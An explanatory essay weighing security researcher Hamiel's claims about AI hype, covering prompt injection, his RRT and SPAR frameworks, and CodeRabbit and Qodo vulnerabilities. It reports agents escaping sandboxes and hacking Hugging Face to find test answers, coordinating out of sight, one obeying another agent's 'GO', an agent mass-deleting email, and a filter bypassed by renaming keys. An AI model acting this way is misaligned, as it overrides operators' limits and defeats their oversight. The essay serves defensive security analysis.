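Developers often adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period, which could inflate all these figures. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI. Commits settled about 23% higher after developers adopted Docker, compared with 109% higher for AI agents that work alongside the developer, so busyness explains only a small part of the effect.

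They also looked at whether anyone used the extra software. New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the new apps are poor or users haven't found them yet, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which doesn't need to attract outside users.

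### Technical debt

There is less evidence on whether AI-written code becomes a burden later. Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, argue, as Hamiel does, that careless use creates technical debt, which makes systems unstable and hard to expand. An earlier study by Hao He and others found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor had faster development in the short term and more complex code in the long term.

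*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a controlled experiment, points the other way. Developers working without AI extended code that a stranger had written with or without an AI assistant. They were about 12.5% faster on the AI-assisted code, though the uncertainty range included no difference and a small slowdown. The experiment found no clear penalty, but it covered only a developer's first encounter with the code, so it can't show what happens after years of AI-assisted additions. All this research concerns code that AI helped to write, so it doesn't test Hamiel's 2023 warning about applications that depend on an LLM while they run.

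### The Bun port

The strongest case against Hamiel's doubts is a project that review did not slow down. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner, the creator of the JavaScript runner Bun, described how Claude ported about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a stake in Claude's reputation.

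That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read carefully. Supervision at this speed has to rely on automatic checks, which suit a port because the old program already defines what the new one should do. A computer can run both on the same input and compare the results. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, also rejects many kinds of memory error. As with proofs in Lean, the AI can keep trying until its work passes.

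Facets.cloud uses the same method on a smaller scale. Raveendran told Hamiel that his company's AI runs a scanner on the code it has just written and fixes what the scanner reports. Hamiel recommends that two people also review any critical part of a program, even if AI wrote it. A project like Bun can do this if the team knows which parts are critical, but he admits that this is not always obvious to the people writing the code.

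AI may also be speeding up a whole organisation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation at Anthropic by METR, which estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Better models are a final product, so their rate of improvement measures productivity more directly than a count of commits does. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence, and most of the tests used tasks with clear answers.

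Results are less impressive on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Most software projects fall between office tasks like these and a port. Computers can check much of the code, but someone still has to decide what the program should do and whether users need it.

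## His argument that hype leads to unsafe deployment and misplaced priorities

In March 2023, Hamiel called building LLMs into applications the largest security risk, ahead of criminals using ChatGPT. OpenAI had just announced plugins that would let ChatGPT act through other companies' services. Hamiel imagined someone tricking a previously secure application into ordering a pizza on a celebrity's credit card.

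Hamiel compared an LLM to "a single interface with an unlimited number of undocumented protocols". People can phrase a request in endless ways, so developers can't know at launch all the ways the model might fail. They may also be unable to fix a failure, because the model usually runs on another company's servers.

### Prompt injection

The best-known failure of this kind is prompt injection, in which an LLM follows an attacker's text as if it were a legitimate instruction. Hamiel gave a small demonstration in *Reducing The Impact of Prompt Injection Attacks Through Design* (2023). A program asks an LLM whether a text contains the word "attack" and expects the answer True or False. When he tested a text that contained both the word and a planted instruction, the model answered False.

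Prompt injection works because each request to a model combines the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and the new text, and the model processes them all as one input. Developers can label the parts or put marks around the untrusted text, but nothing forces the model to follow the labels. Hamiel described such measures as begging the application not to do something. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, but developers can send a database the command and the user's data separately, which they can't do with an LLM.

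In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user can attack an LLM by planting instructions in a web page, document or log file for it to read. Others shared Hamiel's concern about this in 2023. According to CISPA, a German research centre whose staff had reported such flaws that February, Germany's information security agency advised companies to assess the risk before building LLMs into applications.

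Hamiel predicted that prompt injection was "here to stay", and so far he has been right. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported on a review of 100 agents in commercial use, in which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. That figure depends heavily on which agents and which document the testers chose, but even a much higher pass rate would leave many agents open to attack. Extra training may not solve the problem either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that training on more attacks had made agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

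### RRT and the email assistant

Hamiel thought nobody could fully prevent prompt injection, so he proposed limiting the damage through three design steps: Refrain, Restrict and Trap (RRT). An example application is an assistant that reads a manager's email, summarises it, drafts replies and tidies the inbox.

Hamiel advises developers to refrain from using an LLM wherever something else will do. Leaving it out completely is the only guaranteed protection. He tells them to ask what the consequences of a failure or manipulation would be, and what the LLM adds that other methods can't. Moving newsletters to a folder needs only an ordinary rule, for example, while summarising a long exchange is a better use of an LLM.

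The next step is to restrict what the LLM can access. Hamiel gives the example of an injected command that deletes email, which is bad if it deletes one person's messages but far worse if it deletes the whole company's. The assistant should therefore have only the manager's permissions, with no access to colleagues' mailboxes or other applications. Hamiel would also restrict untrusted text, but that hardly helps here because an email assistant has to read messages from strangers.

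He wants a person to approve any command that could do serious damage. The assistant could summarise and draft freely, but would need the user's click before it sends, forwards or deletes anything. The software around the model has to enforce this. An agent called OpenClaw mass-deleted the emails of an alignment director at Meta, as Conway recounts in *Losing the Agent Game*. She had told it to confirm before acting, according to DevX, but that was only an instruction to the model. A mail program that required her click before deleting anything would have stopped it.

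Taking a tool away doesn't always make an agent safe. *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies, describes an agent that had no tool for deleting emails. To keep something confidential, it disabled its whole email client instead, and nobody had properly verified that the sensitive information was gone.

Trapping means checking what goes into the model and what comes out. For the email assistant, a filter could limit the length of messages, block replies that contain a card number, or hold back mail to unknown addresses. It can't reliably recognise a malicious instruction, because the attacker can always reword it. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports that the coding tool Cursor refused to find secret keys in a project until researchers at the security firm Zenity called the keys "apples". A filter would also miss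 a summary that leaves out the most important point, since nothing in its form looks wrong.

All this makes the assistant less useful. A manager who has to approve forty actions a day may stop reading them, or decide that the assistant isn't worth having. Hamiel's first step allows for deciding against the assistant, but vendors have little reason to recommend that.

### SPAR

RRT is for people who design applications. For judging a finished product, Hamiel offers SPAR, which stands for Security, Privacy, Alignment and Reliability. He told The AI Summit that a product lacking any one of them isn't safe to use. A company thinking of buying the email assistant could ask:

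- **Security:** can a stranger's message make it leak or delete mail?
- **Privacy:** where does the vendor store the mail, and does it train models on it?
- **Alignment:** does the assistant act in the user's best interests?
- **Reliability:** does it summarise messages correctly every time?

SPAR doesn't set a passing score. Applied literally, it would fail any assistant that lets an LLM read messages from strangers, since Hamiel says there is no complete protection against prompt injection. It works better as a reminder that doing well on one question doesn't make up for doing badly on another. For example, an assistant that never leaks a message can still drive away a customer by misreporting what the customer wrote.

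### The Black Hat research

Hamiel's main evidence of unsafe deployment is the research he and his colleague Nils Amiet presented at Black Hat USA in August 2025. They looked for vulnerabilities in AI-powered developer productivity tools, which Hamiel wrote extend "far beyond AI coding assistants" (*Hack To The Future Slides And Content*, 2025). The tools included CodeRabbit and Qodo Merge, which review proposed code changes.

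In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) described the most serious finding, that CodeRabbit ran one of its conventional code-checking programs, RuboCop, outside the sandbox meant to isolate untrusted code. This let the researchers run their own program on CodeRabbit's production server (remote code execution, or RCE). There they found passwords and keys, including one that let them read and change customers' code.

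An attacker could have copied private code or replaced downloadable software with malware, which would then have spread to the software's users. Amiet put the reach at a million repositories, the number CodeRabbit said it reviewed. The true reach was probably somewhat smaller, because the key worked on GitHub and, as he noted, some of those repositories were probably on other platforms. CodeRabbit had more than 80,000 installations on GitHub. The researchers confirmed the access on a few of them and stopped.

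They reported the flaw on 24 January 2025. In *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), CodeRabbit's chief executive called it an oversight and took full responsibility. The company disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced the exposed passwords and keys within three, and deployed a full fix within twelve. It found no other service running outside the sandbox and no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data.

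Qodo had a comparable problem that could have let an attacker take over its cloud infrastructure and gain write access to its customers' code, according to Amiet (2026) in *How We Exploited Qodo*. After an earlier disclosure, Qodo had issued patches and admitted communicating poorly with the researcher. Other vendors never replied to Kudelski, and in August 2025 Amiet wrote that their products were still vulnerable.

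Hamiel told The AI Summit that almost none of these attacks used prompt injection. The CodeRabbit flaw would have been just as dangerous in a code reviewer with no LLM. CodeRabbit's AI flagged the researchers' submission as a critical security risk while the server was running it. This supports Hamiel's view that most AI security is ordinary application security, but it weakens the case that AI itself makes these products unsafe.

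Hamiel uses "RCE (remote code execution) as a service" to describe AI products that run code they are given as a normal feature, although security teams usually treat outsiders' ability to do so as an emergency. In the talk SC Media covered, he called generative AI "over-scoped" because the same system answers questions about Shakespeare and helps write software. People expect it to handle any task, so they give it access to everything. He recommended specialised AI systems instead, and told the audience to treat agents "like drunk robots" that should not have unsupervised access.

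### Whether hype caused the flaws

These findings show that companies put unsafe products on the market, but Hamiel's evidence that hype was the reason is mostly his own judgement. He summed up the vendors' attitude as "speed above everything else", according to ReversingLabs, a security company that reported on the talk.

Companies also rush for reasons other than hype, and Amiet conceded in the talk that many of the problems came from developers who knew too little about security. That explanation doesn't fit CodeRabbit's flaw very well, because the company already used sandboxes as standard and had failed to sandbox one program. Hype may have encouraged the haste that led to the mistake, but neither company's account shows that it did.

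Competition may also lead to unsafe deployment. MalwareTech's *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too* (2025) argues that companies add half-finished chatbots to their products to win customers from competitors. This partly fits Hamiel's account, since an AI label attracts customers only if they already think well of AI. But a product that really works would create the same competition. Amiet himself called CodeRabbit very useful and said it could save developers a lot of time.

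CodeRabbit fixed its flaw within a day, while other vendors in the same market didn't answer. They all faced much the same hype, so differences in their security practices must explain part of the outcome. A proper test would compare AI products with other new software from companies of similar age and size. If the AI products had more serious flaws, or requested more access than they needed, that would support Hamiel's explanation.

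His claim about access is the most convincing part of the argument. Someone who believes that an agent can handle anything has reason to give it broad permissions. Yet the Meta director worked on AI safety and presumably knew the risks. She called it a rookie mistake, which suggests that convenience can have the same effect as hype.

### Whether companies worry about the wrong things

Hamiel gave an early example of misplaced priorities in *More than ChatGPT* (2023). Companies were banning ChatGPT to protect confidential data, but he thought there was at least as great a danger from employees experimenting with LLMs on their own, which a ban on one product does little to prevent.

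More recent support comes from the research firm Forrester (2026), whose analysts attended that year's Black Hat. They found that AI and newly funded marketing budgets had crowded out discussion of familiar risks, including the security of critical infrastructure, browsers and mobile devices. Deepfakes and the manipulation of employees barely came up. But what speakers and sponsors want to discuss at a conference may differ from what companies spend money on. Much of the AI discussion was also about securing agents, which Hamiel wants companies to take seriously.

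Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who also sits on the Black Hat review board, expects old-fashioned vulnerabilities to become the main problem again. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026), he recalls the worms of the early 2000s, programs that spread by themselves because nearly all computers had the same flaws. Even the strong security team at the investment bank where he worked couldn't keep them out. Microsoft later stopped developing Windows features for two months to retrain 8,500 employees in secure design, and attackers came to depend more on deception. Healey thinks AI will reverse this shift by finding flaws faster than organisations can patch them, which takes 243 days on average.

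If Healey is right, attackers using AI may be the larger danger in the near term, contrary to Hamiel's 2023 ranking. The surge in recorded flaws during 2026 also supports this view. But Shlomo Kramer writes in *The Hugging Face incident exposes the wrong AI security debate* (2026) that controlling agents is becoming companies' number one security challenge. He runs a security company, so he has a commercial interest in that claim.

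The two dangers are also becoming harder to separate because criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

Hamiel's practical advice holds up better than his ranking because it helps against both dangers. He told The AI Summit that companies should go back to basics by making an inventory of their applications, since they can't protect what they don't know about, and setting up a programme to keep those applications secure. A company that has done this knows where a newly discovered flaw affects it and which of its products contain an LLM.

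AI won't do all of this work for them. Forrester reported a study by the security company 1Password in which only 26% of LLM-written patches fully fixed the flaw without changing the application's intended behavior. More than half left a way to attack the application, introduced a new flaw, or both.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 showed how misleading the clumsy image of "drunk robots" can be. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents that were supposed to have no internet access gained it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

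The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers, the processes that handle uploaded data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events. The company detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI and found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

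These agents could plan and cooperate. Many were meant to work alone, but they left one another messages on a shared server and divided up the work. When OpenAI rebuilt the server and wiped the messages, the agents set up a new message board within days.

Their judgement was much worse than their hacking. Most already had the answer they needed, but they had read online that the test also checked how a solution had been found. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days to get past that check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the effort did nothing for their scores.

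One agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and continued. It treated text from a source with no authority as an instruction, which is the mistake that prompt injection relies on. Other agents saw the same message board and refused to take part.

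Hamiel's phrase therefore describes the agents' judgement fairly well but badly understates their ability. This matters for anyone designing safeguards, because a single barrier may stop a drunk robot, but these agents found flaws in the barrier that its makers didn't know about.

OpenAI had also neglected some basics. Many of the test environments shared the same login details. When a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

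The technical report concludes that limited permissions, isolation and strong authentication remain "as vital as ever", but that no company should rely on any one of them alone. It recommends several independent controls for each security goal. For the email assistant, this would mean limiting its permissions, requiring approval outside the model and separately blocking unusual outgoing mail. An agent that got past one control would still face the others.
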